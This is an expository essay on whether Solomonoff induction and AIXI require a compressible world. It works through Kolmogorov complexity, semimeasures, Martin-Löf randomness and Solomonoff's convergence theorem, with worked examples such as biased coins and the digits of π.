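# Does universal induction need a compressible world? Solomonoff prediction and AIXI in environments without regularity

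## Prediction, complexity and Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method that predicts the continuation of a sequence by combining all the predictions that computer programs can make. AIXI is an agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. Many people hold that both work only in a compressible world, roughly one whose history a short program could reproduce. The question is whether the theorems behind them need that condition.

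### Predicting one bit at a time

A source emits a sequence of bits. Before each bit arrives, a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 using only the earlier bits. A predictor is therefore a fixed rule that maps any finite string of bits to a pair of probabilities.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that classification, regression and concept learning all reduce to sequence prediction. Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction* gives the example of a robot with a camera. The frames form one enormous sequence, so predicting what the robot will see at sunrise means predicting how that sequence continues.

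A predictor also defines a probability distribution over whole sequences. The product of the probabilities it gives to each successive bit of a string x is the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. Conversely, the probability of the bit a after x is μ(xa)/μ(x), where xa means x followed by a.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer once it has a description of it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x. The million-bit string 010101… has a complexity of perhaps a few hundred bits, because a short program can print it by writing 01 half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one containing the whole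 record. Programs here are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−length), summed over all programs, therefore total at most one, so they can serve as probabilities or weights.

The value of K(x) depends on the machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

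K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

Putting an interpreter for V, written in the language of U, in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x. This proves the theorem, with the constant c equal to the length of the interpreter. Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, a translation of his 1971 dissertation, credits the theorem to Andrei Kolmogorov and, independently, to Ray Solomonoff. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff used complexity as an auxiliary concept in developing a universal prior probability.

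The theorem hardly constrains the complexity of any single string. Its constant does not depend on x, but it does depend on the two machines, and it has no bound across all machines. For example, a machine could print the earlier record of a million coin tosses when its input is 1, and behave like an ordinary universal machine on whatever follows an initial 0. This machine is universal, and the record has complexity 1 on it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) makes the general point that if the string is fixed before the machines are chosen, the two complexities can differ by any amount. If the two machines are fixed in advance, however, the theorem implies that the difference between their complexities per bit goes to zero for longer and longer beginnings of a sequence, because the constant is divided by a growing length.

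### Computable laws and why their mixture is not computable

A probability measure μ over binary sequences gives the empty string probability one and splits the probability of each string x between its two continuations, so that μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). It is a computable measure, or computable law, if some program can calculate μ(x) for any x to any desired accuracy. The simplest example is a fair coin, which gives every string of n bits probability 2^(−n). A coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7 gives a string with k ones and n−k zeros probability 0.7^k × 0.3^(n−k). Any other bias also gives a computable measure if a program can calculate the bias. A single computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π, defines a computable law that gives probability one to every beginning of that sequence and zero to all other strings. Deterministic rules are therefore a special case of probabilistic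 ones.

Someone who knows only that the law is computable can hedge over all of them. There are countably many programs, hence countably many computable measures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and one can give each a positive weight w_i, with the weights summing to at most one, and form the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w_i μ_i(x).

The mixture's prediction for the next bit is a weighted average of its members' predictions, and each observed bit shifts weight towards the members that gave it a high probability. This is ordinary Bayesian learning with a very large hypothesis class. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff already included this mixture among the models in his 1964 paper and remarked that it is not computable.

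The trouble is the list. To add up the sum, a program would have to run through all the computable measures, and no program can produce them. The obstacle is easiest to see with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program listed every computable function that always returns an answer, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would also be computable and would also always return an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. Cunning in the choice of weights does not help either. A mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each member gives it, and Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states that nothing computable can do this for all computable measures at once. (The reason goes back to an argument of Hilary Putnam's, which turns any computable predictor into a recipe for a computable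 sequence on which it fails.)

### Semimeasures

Nobody can list only the programs that always return an answer, but anyone can list all programs by writing down every possible text. The solution is to expand the class to include all programs, although some of them run forever and produce nothing.

This can be carried over to probabilities with a monotone machine, which reads input bits in one direction, writes output bits in one direction and never erases. Suppose its input bits are tosses of a fair coin, and let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Some machines stop writing on some inputs. For example, a machine might copy its input unless the first bit is 1, in which case it writes that 1 and nothing more. Then ν(1) = 1/2, but ν(10) + ν(11) = 0 because the output never continues after an initial 1. A function like this is a semimeasure, which satisfies only the inequality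 ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

Such a ν need not be computable, but it is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach its values from below. The program runs the machine for t steps on all inputs of up to t bits and adds up the probabilities of those inputs whose output already begins with x. As t grows, the total rises towards ν(x). We cannot tell at any stage how far the total is from ν(x), because an input that has produced nothing so far may still produce something later.

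Levin proved that the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the distributions that monotone machines produce when fed coin tosses (apart from a technicality about the empty string). Because the machines can be listed, the semimeasures can be too. Levin also showed that the class contains a semimeasure that, for any given member of the class, assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that member assigns it. No computable measure does this for all computable measures, which Levin gives as one reason for introducing the wider class, which includes every computable measure.

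### The universal predictor M, defined twice

Solomonoff's M has one definition in terms of random programs. Feed coin tosses to a universal monotone machine U, and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p. (A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it already yields x.) Short programs contribute most, and every program that fits the data contributes something.

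The other definition is a weighted mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν from below.

The two forms agree because a program for U consists of a code for some machine T_i followed by an input for T_i. When the programs are grouped by machine, the code for T_i contributes a factor of 2^(−length of the code) and the inputs add up to T_i's semimeasure. The sum over random programs is therefore a weighted mixture of semimeasures. Textbooks had long treated the two forms as equal up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that, again leaving aside the empty string, every M of either form is exactly an M of the other for a suitable choice of universal machine or weights.

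The property on which nearly everything else rests is dominance, and it takes one line. All terms of the mixture are positive or zero, so dropping all but one of them can only make the sum smaller:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) for every string x and every ν in the class.

With the machine form, the factor may differ by a constant that depends on U. If a law can be described in 100 bits, M gives every string at least 2^(−100) of the probability the law gives it. This fraction is tiny, but it is the same for a string of ten bits as for one of ten billion.

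Levin shows that after a run of n zeros, M typically assigns a probability of about 1/n to a 1. This is because a program that prints n zeros and then a 1 has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits for most n. The probability is higher for the few n that have a much shorter description, such as large powers of two.

There is some reason not to infer a preference for compressible data directly from the formula with the program lengths. Sterkenburg's earlier *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that the same class of functions results if the fair coin that feeds the machine is replaced by a biased one, or by almost any other computable source of input, and the term 2^(−|p|) then no longer appears. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg concludes that the provable results rest on dominance and that it is unclear what the talk of simplicity adds. The formula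 alone therefore does not settle what the world must be like for M to predict well.

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed prior probabilities based on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. The paper contains few rigorous results, as Solomonoff acknowledges in the abstract. Levin supplied the framework of semimeasures in 1970 and 1971 and fixed a flaw in the original definition. Solomonoff (1978) then proved the convergence theorem, by which M's predictions approach the true probabilities when a computable law generates the data.

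### Log loss and normalisation

Log loss is a score for comparing predictors. At each step, a predictor's loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the bit that occurred. A predictor that assigns 50% to each possible bit loses one bit whatever happens. Assigning 99% to the bit that occurred gives a loss of about 0.015 bits, and assigning it 1% gives a loss of about 6.6 bits.

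Over a whole string x = x₁…xₙ the losses add up, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The factors of that product are

M(x₁)/M(empty) × M(x₁x₂)/M(x₁) × … × M(x₁…xₙ)/M(x₁…xₙ₋₁).

Each numerator cancels against the next denominator. M(empty) is 1 in the machine form, so what remains is M(x), and the total log loss is −log₂ M(x). Nothing about the origin of the string enters into this. Compressibility does come in at this point, though, since M(x) is close to 2^(−K(x)): by the estimate that Hutter gives, −log₂ M(x) and K(x) differ by at most a multiple of K(n), plus a constant, and K(n) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n. The total loss of M on a long string is thus roughly the length of the string's shortest program. (Using 2^(−K(x)) itself as a predictor is not an equally good idea, because it does not obey the chain rule that made the factors cancel.)

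A remaining defect is that M is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to less than one. The missing probability belongs to programs that write x and then nothing more. Wood and colleagues show that this gap is never zero. As a share of M(x), it is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), where n is the length of x, because one can always add an instruction to stop after n bits to a program for x. If another bit always comes, M wastes that share. For example, a predictor that gives 45% to 0 and 45% to 1 has a log loss of 1.15 bits per step, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that gives 50% to each.

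Normalisation hands the missing share back in proportion. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives Solomonoff's formula, in which the normalised M′ starts at one for the empty string and then follows

M′(xa) = M′(x) × M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

The denominator is always smaller than M(x), so M′(x) is never below M(x). Dominance therefore still holds, and the total loss, now −log₂ M′(x), is no greater than before.

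After normalisation, a program can still approximate M′, but no longer from below, so the approximations may move up and down before they settle. This matters less for prediction than it seems, because Sterkenburg proves that the unnormalised predictions M(xa)/M(x) are not lower semicomputable either. Their approximations are ratios of two rising quantities, so they can also move both ways. He also raises an objection that normalisation does not answer. If a predictor that is merely approximable in the limit is acceptable, why choose this one instead of a mixture over all measures that are approximable in the limit?

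### The choice of universal machine

Each universal machine has its own M, so Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, speak of a set of Solomonoff priors. Any two of these priors dominate each other, so their values of −log₂ M(x) differ by at most a fixed number of bits on any string, however long. This is the invariance theorem again, with the same weakness that the fixed number can be enormous. Sterkenburg also points out that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

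Universal predictors based on different machines can make very different predictions, as a made-up example shows. The result of Wood and colleagues allows any positive weights that a program can approximate from below, so some universal machine corresponds to a mixture with weight 0.999 on the law "a thousand zeros, then ones forever" and 0.001 on some ordinary M. After a thousand zeros, this predictor gives a 1 a probability of at least 99.9%, whereas a more usual choice of machine would make another zero very likely. The predictor is still universal. If the next bit is a zero, the favoured law is ruled out, the predictor from then on predicts as the ordinary M does, and its total loss exceeds that of the ordinary M by at most ten bits. Solomonoff discussed how far the results depend on the machine in his 1964 paper, and Sterkenburg reports that many still regard this dependence as a main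 challenge for the theory.

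## What it means for an environment to be compressible

Calling the world compressible can mean three things. It can mean that the world's history is a computable sequence, which a single finite program prints in full. It can mean that, from some point on, every initial segment of the data has a program shorter than itself by a fixed fraction, such as a tenth. Or it can mean only that a computable law generates the data, though every bit may still be random.

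### How the three properties relate

A computable sequence also has the other two properties. Suppose a program of 300 bits prints the binary digits of π without end. A program for only the first n digits must also contain n, which takes a little more than log₂ n bits. The first million digits need roughly 330 bits and the first billion roughly 340, so the saving soon approaches 100%. The law is computable too, since a deterministic rule is a special case of a probabilistic one.

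A computable law does not guarantee that an environment can be compressed. The law of a fair coin takes one line to write down, but its tosses are almost always incompressible. A coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten has an equally simple law, and long sequences of its tosses can be compressed to a little under half their length.

A steady saving is possible even when neither the sequence nor its law is computable. Suppose we list all programs in order and write 1 for each program that eventually halts and 0 for each that runs forever. No program can print this whole list, because no program can decide which programs halt. But if we know how many of the first million programs halt, we can recover the first million bits. We run those programs side by side until that many have halted, then write 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The count takes only 20 bits, so a very short program can print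 this stretch of the list. A longer stretch needs a new count, and no single program can compute the count for every length. The law that gives the whole list probability one is therefore uncomputable, even though the list is extremely compressible.

### Code lengths for a thousand bits

The table compares four sources, leaving out the small, fixed number of bits needed to describe each one. For the three sources that involve chance, the answers hold with probability one.

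| Source of the 1,000 bits | Approximate code length | Computable sequence? | Steady saving? | Computable law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits of π | a short program plus about 10 bits for the length | yes | yes, approaching 100% | yes |
| Coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9 | 469 bits | no | yes, about 53% | yes |
| Random bits, each written twice | 500 bits | no | yes, 50% | yes |
| Fair coin | 1,000 bits | no | no | yes |

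The figure of 469 comes from the entropy of the biased coin, which is the average log loss per toss of a predictor that knows the bias:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

A simple code nearly reaches this figure. Suppose the record contains exactly 100 zeros. About 2^464 strings of 1,000 bits have 100 zeros, so a program can identify the record by its number of zeros (10 bits) and its position in an ordered list of those strings (465 bits). The code length varies between records, with a standard deviation of about 30 bits, mainly because the number of zeros varies.

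*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) includes a theorem relating complexity to entropy for any computable distribution P over strings. The average complexity of a string is at least the entropy of P and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for P. The lower bound holds because self-delimiting programs form a code, and Claude Shannon proved that no such code can have an average length below the entropy. The upper bound holds because a program can contain a description of P and use the code that Shannon's method builds from it.

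The term K(P) is small for the sources in the table, but it can be large. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes a source with only two possible messages, whose entropy is at most one bit even though both messages can be arbitrarily complex. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a more extreme example, a law that assigns probability one to a single complex string. The entropy is zero, but the string's complexity may exceed its length. This does not contradict the theorem, because any description of the law is also a description of the string. Entropy is a good estimate of code length only when the law is much simpler than the data.

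### Why π looks random

The digits of π have a very short program, but ordinary statistical tests hardly distinguish them from random digits. Peter Trueb counted blocks of up to three digits for *Digit Statistics of the First 22.4 Trillion Decimal Digits of Pi* (2016), and all the frequencies fitted the hypothesis that π is normal. (A number is normal in base 10 if every block of k digits has a limiting frequency of 10^(−k). Nobody has proved this for π.)

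In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) used 314 trillion digits of π in place of a random number generator. They read successive groups of digits as the coordinates of points in a unit square and counted the points inside a quarter circle. For random points, the expected share inside is π/4. About 17.6 trillion of the 22.4 trillion points fell inside, which gives an estimate of 3.14159313 for π. This is 1.4 standard errors from the true value, which would be unremarkable for random digits.

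One result conflicts with the others. Roba and Podnieks (2025), in *Digits of pi*, measured how far the running sum of the digits strayed from its expected value. Over the first ten billion digits of π, the standardised deviation mostly stayed between 0 and 1.6, whereas they had looked for a bell curve centred on zero. They found no evidence that the digits obey the central limit theorem or the law of the iterated logarithm, two standard laws about sums of random quantities. I do not think this counts for much against the other tests.

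Running sums of truly random digits often behave the same way. Each sum differs from the one before by a single digit, so a sum that has drifted above its expected value tends to stay there. By the arcsine law, about 41% of long random walks spend more than 90% of their time on one side of the starting point.

None of these tests checks whether the digits are those of π. A test that compared the data with the output of a π program would reject them at once.

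### Most strings have no short program

A counting argument shows how rare compressible strings are. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by more than 20 bits has fewer than n − 20 bits itself, and the number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−21) = 2^(n−20) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^20 strings of a given length (less than one in a million) can have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) gives the argument for any number of bits.

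The argument holds for any machine on which each program has a single output. A rigged machine, such as the one that prints a million recorded tosses from a one-bit program, can change which strings have short programs, but it cannot make such strings common. The argument gives every string equal weight, as a fair coin does, so it cannot establish whether real data are compressible.

### Martin-Löf randomness

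Extending incompressibility to infinite sequences takes some care because, if programs need not be self-delimiting, every infinite sequence has infinitely many beginnings that can be compressed, each by about log₂ n bits, where n is its length. Suppose the first m bits of a sequence are string number N in a list of all strings ordered by length. The next N bits of the sequence can then serve as the program. The machine counts the program's bits to get N, looks up string number N, and prints it followed by the program itself. This produces m + N bits from a program of N bits plus a constant, a saving of about m bits, and m is about log₂ N. The construction works for every m because the machine gets N from the program's length, so no extra bits are needed to encode it.

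Per Martin-Löf defined randomness through statistical tests. A Martin-Löf test is a list U₁, U₂ and so on of sets of infinite binary sequences. Under the fair-coin law, U_i has probability at most 2^(−i), and a program can list the finite beginnings that place a sequence in U_i. A sequence fails the test if it lies in every U_i, which amounts to rejecting the fair coin at every significance level. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes all such tests.

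For example, let U_i contain the sequences whose first i pairs of bits are all 00 or 11. This set has probability 2^(−i), and a sequence made entirely of such pairs lies in every U_i, so the test rejects it. To reject the binary digits of π, let U_i contain the sequences that begin with the first i of those digits. Every computable sequence fails a test of this kind. Each test rejects a set of probability zero, and there are only countably many tests, so a fair coin produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability one.

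The Levin–Schnorr theorem, which Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr proved independently, connects these tests with self-delimiting programs. An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

K(x₁…xₙ) ≥ n − c.

One half of the proof uses compression to define a test. Let U_c contain every sequence that has some beginning x with a program more than c bits shorter than x. A fair coin produces such a beginning x of n bits with probability 2^(−n), which is less than 2^(−c) × 2^(−K(x)). The sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings is at most one, so U_c has probability at most 2^(−c). If there is no limit to how many bits programs can save on a sequence's beginnings, the sequence lies in every U_c and fails the test.

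The other half shows that a sequence that fails the test can be compressed. For each i, a program can list non-overlapping beginnings that make up the set U_2i, and their probabilities total at most 2^(−2i). Giving each beginning a code word i bits shorter than itself multiplies this total by 2^i, to at most 2^(−i). The sum over all i is then at most one, so a self-delimiting code with these lengths exists. A sequence that lies in every U_2i has, for each i, a beginning that this code shortens by i bits, and using the universal machine instead adds at most a constant number of bits.

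### The betting form

Schnorr also characterised randomness in terms of gambling. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each bit, divides the current capital between bets on 0 and 1. The money on the correct bit doubles and the rest is lost. So the capital before each bit is the average of the two possible capitals after it, and a function on strings with this property is called a martingale. The gambler succeeds on a sequence if the capital is unbounded. Schnorr proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no lower semicomputable martingale succeeds on it.

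On a sequence in which every bit appears twice in a row, the gambler can bet nothing on the first bit of each pair and everything on the second bit matching it, which doubles the capital every two bits. On the coin with bias 0.9, the gambler can put 90% on 1 and 10% on 0, which multiplies the capital by 1.8 when the toss is 1 and by 0.2 when it is 0. The capital grows by an average of 0.531 doublings per toss, which is one minus the coin's entropy of 0.469 bits.

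The phrase "lower semicomputable" matters because some sequences are not Martin-Löf random even though no computable martingale succeeds on them. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) attributes this result to Schnorr. Franklin and Porter report that he objected to Martin-Löf randomness, the stronger notion, because he saw no reason to require approximations of a martingale from below but not from above. He also objected that a gambler's winnings might grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

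A sequence can also be non-random without being compressible by any fixed fraction of its length. For example, a sequence could have 0 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and fair coin tosses everywhere else. A gambler who bets all their capital on 0 at those positions, and nothing elsewhere, doubles it ten times in the first 1,000 bits and twenty times in the first million. The capital grows without limit, but the number of doublings per bit approaches zero.

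Constructive dimension measures how far an infinite sequence can be compressed. *The Dimensions of Individual Strings and Sequences* introduces it as a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for Martin-Löf random sequences and 0 for computable ones. As *Every Sequence is Decompressible from a Random One* explains, the dimension equals the lower limit of K(x₁…xₙ)/n, the code length per bit, and the strong dimension equals the upper limit. A code can save at least a fixed fraction of the bits on every sufficiently long prefix only if the upper limit is below 1. The two limits can be far apart, for example when blocks of zeros alternate with blocks of coin tosses and each block is vastly longer than everything before it. The code length per bit then swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

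### From code length to log loss

A predictor can serve directly as a betting strategy. A gambler who divides the capital according to M's probabilities has 2^n M(x) after a string x of n bits. The number of doublings is n + log₂ M(x), which is the coin-guesser's total log loss of n bits minus M's total log loss. (M is unnormalised here, so the gambler leaves some money unused at each step.)

Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, places M's loss between two code lengths:

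K(x | n) − constant ≤ −log₂ M(x) ≤ K(x),

where K(x | n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives n as extra input. The upper bound holds because the shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to M(x). For the lower bound, note that the values of M over all strings of n bits total at most one. Shannon's method then provides a code in which x has a code word of about −log₂ M(x) bits, and a program that knows n can decode it by approximating M from below.

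A program for x can include a program for n, so knowing n shortens the shortest program for x by at most K(n) bits plus a constant. M's total log loss on x is therefore K(x), up to a term that grows about as fast as log₂ n. Up to the same term, M beats a predictor that gives each bit probability 1/2 by n − K(x) bits, which is the number of bits saved by compressing x.

For 1,000 tosses of the coin with bias 0.9, the advantage is about 531 bits, less the fixed number of bits needed to identify the law. This corresponds to giving the actual bits a geometric mean probability of 0.72. For random bits written twice, the advantage is about 500 bits, less the fixed number needed to learn the repetition. For a fair coin there is almost never a noticeable advantage.

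The counting argument has an equivalent for all predictors, including uncomputable ones. The probabilities a predictor gives to the strings of n bits add up to at most one, so fewer than 2^(n−20) of those strings can have a probability above 2^(20−n). Any given predictor therefore beats guessing by more than 20 bits on fewer than one string in a million.

The complexity K(x) of an individual string x also limits how well a computable predictor can do on it. The predictor and Shannon's method together give a code for x, so the predictor's total loss plus the length of its own description cannot be much less than K(x). For example, if a record of a million tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, a predictor with a description of 10,000 bits must lose at least about 990,000 bits on it, so the typical probability it gives to the actual tosses cannot be much above 0.503. A predictor can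 do much better only if it has a large part of the record built in. Sterkenburg makes the related point that data are compressible only relative to a method of description, just as they are probable only relative to a distribution.

How far the data can be compressed therefore determines how well any predictor much simpler than the data can do. Whether M does as well as possible depends instead on how its loss compares with that of the best available competitor. For example, M loses about 1,000 bits on 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, but a forecaster who knows the coin is fair loses exactly 1,000.

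## What Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes

Solomonoff's convergence theorem compares M with a forecaster who knows the law behind the data. Suppose the data come from a computable law μ. After the first t − 1 bits, let pₜ be the probability that μ gives to a 1 at step t, and let mₜ be the probability that M gives to it. The theorem, in the form that Hutter gives, is

E[(m₁ − p₁)² + (m₂ − p₂)² + …] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ) + constant,

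where E is the average over data drawn from μ and the constant depends only on the universal machine. The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite average, so with probability one the differences shrink to zero. The only assumption about the data is that their law is computable.

### The proof

The proof starts from dominance. M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x (leaving the constant aside), and taking logarithms gives

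log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ).

The left side is M's total log loss on x minus μ's. Predicting with μ instead of M therefore saves at most K(μ) bits, however long x is.

The next step is to average this inequality over strings of n bits drawn from μ. The average of the left side is the relative entropy between μ and M. The probability of a string is a product of next-bit probabilities, so the relative entropy splits into n terms, one for each step. If the true probability of a 1 is p and M gives it m, the term is

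d(p, m) = p log₂(p/m) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

This is M's average extra loss at that step, and it is never negative. The terms for all steps together average at most K(μ).

Pinsker's inequality then turns extra loss into squared error:

d(p, m) ≥ (2/ln 2) × (p − m)².

For example, assigning a probability of 0.6 to a 1 when the coin is fair adds an average of 0.0294 bits of log loss per toss, and the lower bound from the inequality is 0.0289. Since the extra log loss totals at most K(μ), the squared errors total at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, which is the theorem.

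Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses the same steps for any finite alphabet and any Bayesian mixture that includes the true law. The proof never uses the length of the shortest program for the data.

### How many errors the theorem allows

Suppose K(μ) = 100. The expected sum of squared errors is then at most about 35. Each step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps in an infinite sequence is at most about 3,500.

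An average alone doesn't rule out a fair chance of a much larger number. It implies only that the probability of 9,000 such steps is below 39%. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a sharper bound, which puts this probability below one in 30,000.

The theorem gives no information about when the errors occur. For example, a source that emits a billion zeros and then fair coin tosses forever has a law with a short description. But after the zeros, M gives another zero a probability close to one, so M's error at the first toss is nearly 0.5.

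The theorem also concerns differences between probabilities, not their ratios. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source that emits a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³). It has a 45% chance of emitting only zeros forever. If it does, M still gives a 1 at step n a probability of about 1/n for most n. The difference tends to zero, but M overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows without limit.

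*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) derives a simpler bound for deterministic laws by counting wrong guesses. Suppose μ gives probability one to a single computable sequence x, and each guess is the bit to which M gives the higher probability. Whenever a guess is wrong, M gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so M's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the whole infinite sequence. The number of wrong guesses is therefore at most about K(x). If a 300-bit program prints the digits of π, guessing them this way produces at most about 300 errors in total.

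Leike describes M's convergence as both fast and slow. M soon stops making wrong predictions, but the probability it assigns to the wrong next symbol does not shrink at any computable rate. On a sequence of zeros, for any computable bound that tends to zero, the probability M assigns to a one exceeds that bound at infinitely many steps n, namely at certain large n with very short descriptions.

If the law involves chance, even a forecaster who knows it makes wrong guesses, so the relevant measure is how many more M makes. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.9 and its law has a description of 100 bits. The informed forecaster always guesses 1. M guesses 0 only when it gives a 1 a probability of at most one half. Each such step adds at least 0.531 bits on average to M's excess log loss over the informed forecaster, and the expected total excess is at most 100 bits. The expected number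 of such steps is therefore at most about 188. Each adds 0.8 to the expected number of wrong guesses, so M is expected to make at most about 150 extra ones in an infinite sequence. Leike proves a similar bound for every law whose next-bit probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from one half.

### The fair coin

The tosses of a fair coin are almost always incompressible, but their law is computable, so the theorem applies and M's predictions converge to one half with probability one. If the law takes 20 bits to describe, M's probability for a 1 is below 0.4 or above 0.6 on at most about 700 tosses on average.

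M's prediction converges to one half because the other hypotheses predict worse. A program that prints one fixed sequence has zero weight after its first wrong bit. A coin with bias 0.6 keeps some weight, but its log loss is on average 0.029 bits per toss higher than the fair coin's, so after 1,000 tosses its weight relative to the fair coin has typically fallen by a factor of about 2^29.

The convergence theorem assumes that the data come from a computable law, not that the data are compressible. M can therefore learn the law from incompressible data, although its loss stays high.

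### Uncomputable laws that M can still learn

A computable law is sufficient but not necessary. Hutter's paper on general loss and alphabet shows that the argument still works if the true law is outside the mixture but close to a member of it. If the relative entropy between the true law and that member never exceeds c bits, M's average total extra loss rises by at most c bits.

For example, suppose a coin lands 1 at toss t with probability 1/2 + 1/(10t) if the t-th program halts, and with probability 1/2 − 1/(10t) if it runs forever. These probabilities are uncomputable, because anyone who could calculate them could find out which programs halt. But the coin's relative entropy from a fair coin, summed over all tosses, is less than 0.1 bits. So M predicts this coin almost as well as it predicts a fair coin, and the squares of its errors have a finite expected sum.

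A coin with a fixed but uncomputable bias θ takes M further from the theorem. No computable coin stays within a fixed relative entropy of it, because even a tiny difference in bias costs a little at every toss. But a predictor can learn the bias from the tosses. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule does so by counting. After n tosses with k ones, it gives the next 1 the probability

(k + 1/2)/(n + 1).

The rule is computable because it uses only the counts. On any string of n bits, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most (1/2) log₂ n + 1 bits. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) use this bound in a lemma in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*. M dominates the rule, so M's excess loss is at most this bound plus the length of the rule's description. The growing term, (1/2) log₂ n, is about 10 bits after a million tosses and 15 after a billion.

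Pinsker's inequality again converts this into a bound on errors. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, the expected number of errors above 0.1 is at most about 3,850 in the first million tosses and 4,020 in the first billion. The bound grows very slowly but without limit, so it does not prove that errors of this size ever stop.

Garrabrant, in *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*, asks whether M's probability for a 1 converges to θ with probability one when θ is uncomputable. This property is called weak merging. Leike's results give only almost weak merging, in which M's error averaged over the first n tosses tends to zero with probability one. Errors above 0.1 then take up a vanishing fraction of the tosses, but they could recur forever.

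This stronger convergence also holds for almost every bias, by a short argument. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is a computable law. It describes a source that draws a bias θ at random from a certain distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, then tosses a coin with that bias forever. By Solomonoff's theorem, M's predictions approach those of the rule with probability one when the data come from this source. The rule's predictions approach θ because the frequency of ones does. M's predictions therefore converge to θ with probability one for every θ outside some set of measure zero. Only countably many biases are computable, so nearly all the biases covered are uncomputable. However, the argument does not establish this convergence for any particular uncomputable bias, for which we have only Leike's convergence on average.

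Strong merging is more demanding than either of these. It requires M's probabilities for all events, including those that depend on the whole infinite future, to become correct. M fails this test for all but countably many biases. The true law gives probability one to the event that the long-run frequency of ones is exactly θ. But the events for different biases exclude one another, so M can give positive probability to only countably many of them, and no finite amount of data can raise a probability of zero. Leike gives this argument for every uncomputable bias, but it fails for some of them, because some uncomputable numbers are the long-run frequency of ones in a computable sequence, to which M gives positive probability. Leike also cites a result of Daniil Ryabko's that no predictor merges strongly with every coin, so this failure is not specific to M.

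### A law that M cannot learn

M does much worse on a coin whose bias depends on a hidden sequence. Suppose fair coin tosses determine an infinite sequence s in advance, and the predictor never sees it. At step t, the data coin lands 1 with probability 0.9 if the t-th bit of s is 1, and with probability 0.1 if it is 0. A predictor that knows s loses 0.469 bits per step on average.

M sees only the outcomes, not s. Each outcome matches the corresponding bit of s nine times out of ten, but that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so without knowledge of s the outcomes are distributed exactly like fair coin tosses. With probability one, M's predictions converge to one half, its error relative to the true probability stays near 0.4, and it loses about one bit per step. After a million steps, M's total loss is about 531,000 bits greater than that of someone who knows s. If the outcomes instead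 had a fixed, uncomputable bias, the excess would be about ten bits plus a constant.

Whether this is a failure depends on which law we regard as true. The fair coin is the average of the switching coins over all possible hidden sequences. M learns this average law, and no predictor without information about s can do better in expectation. But M never learns the law with s built in, which is almost certainly uncomputable.

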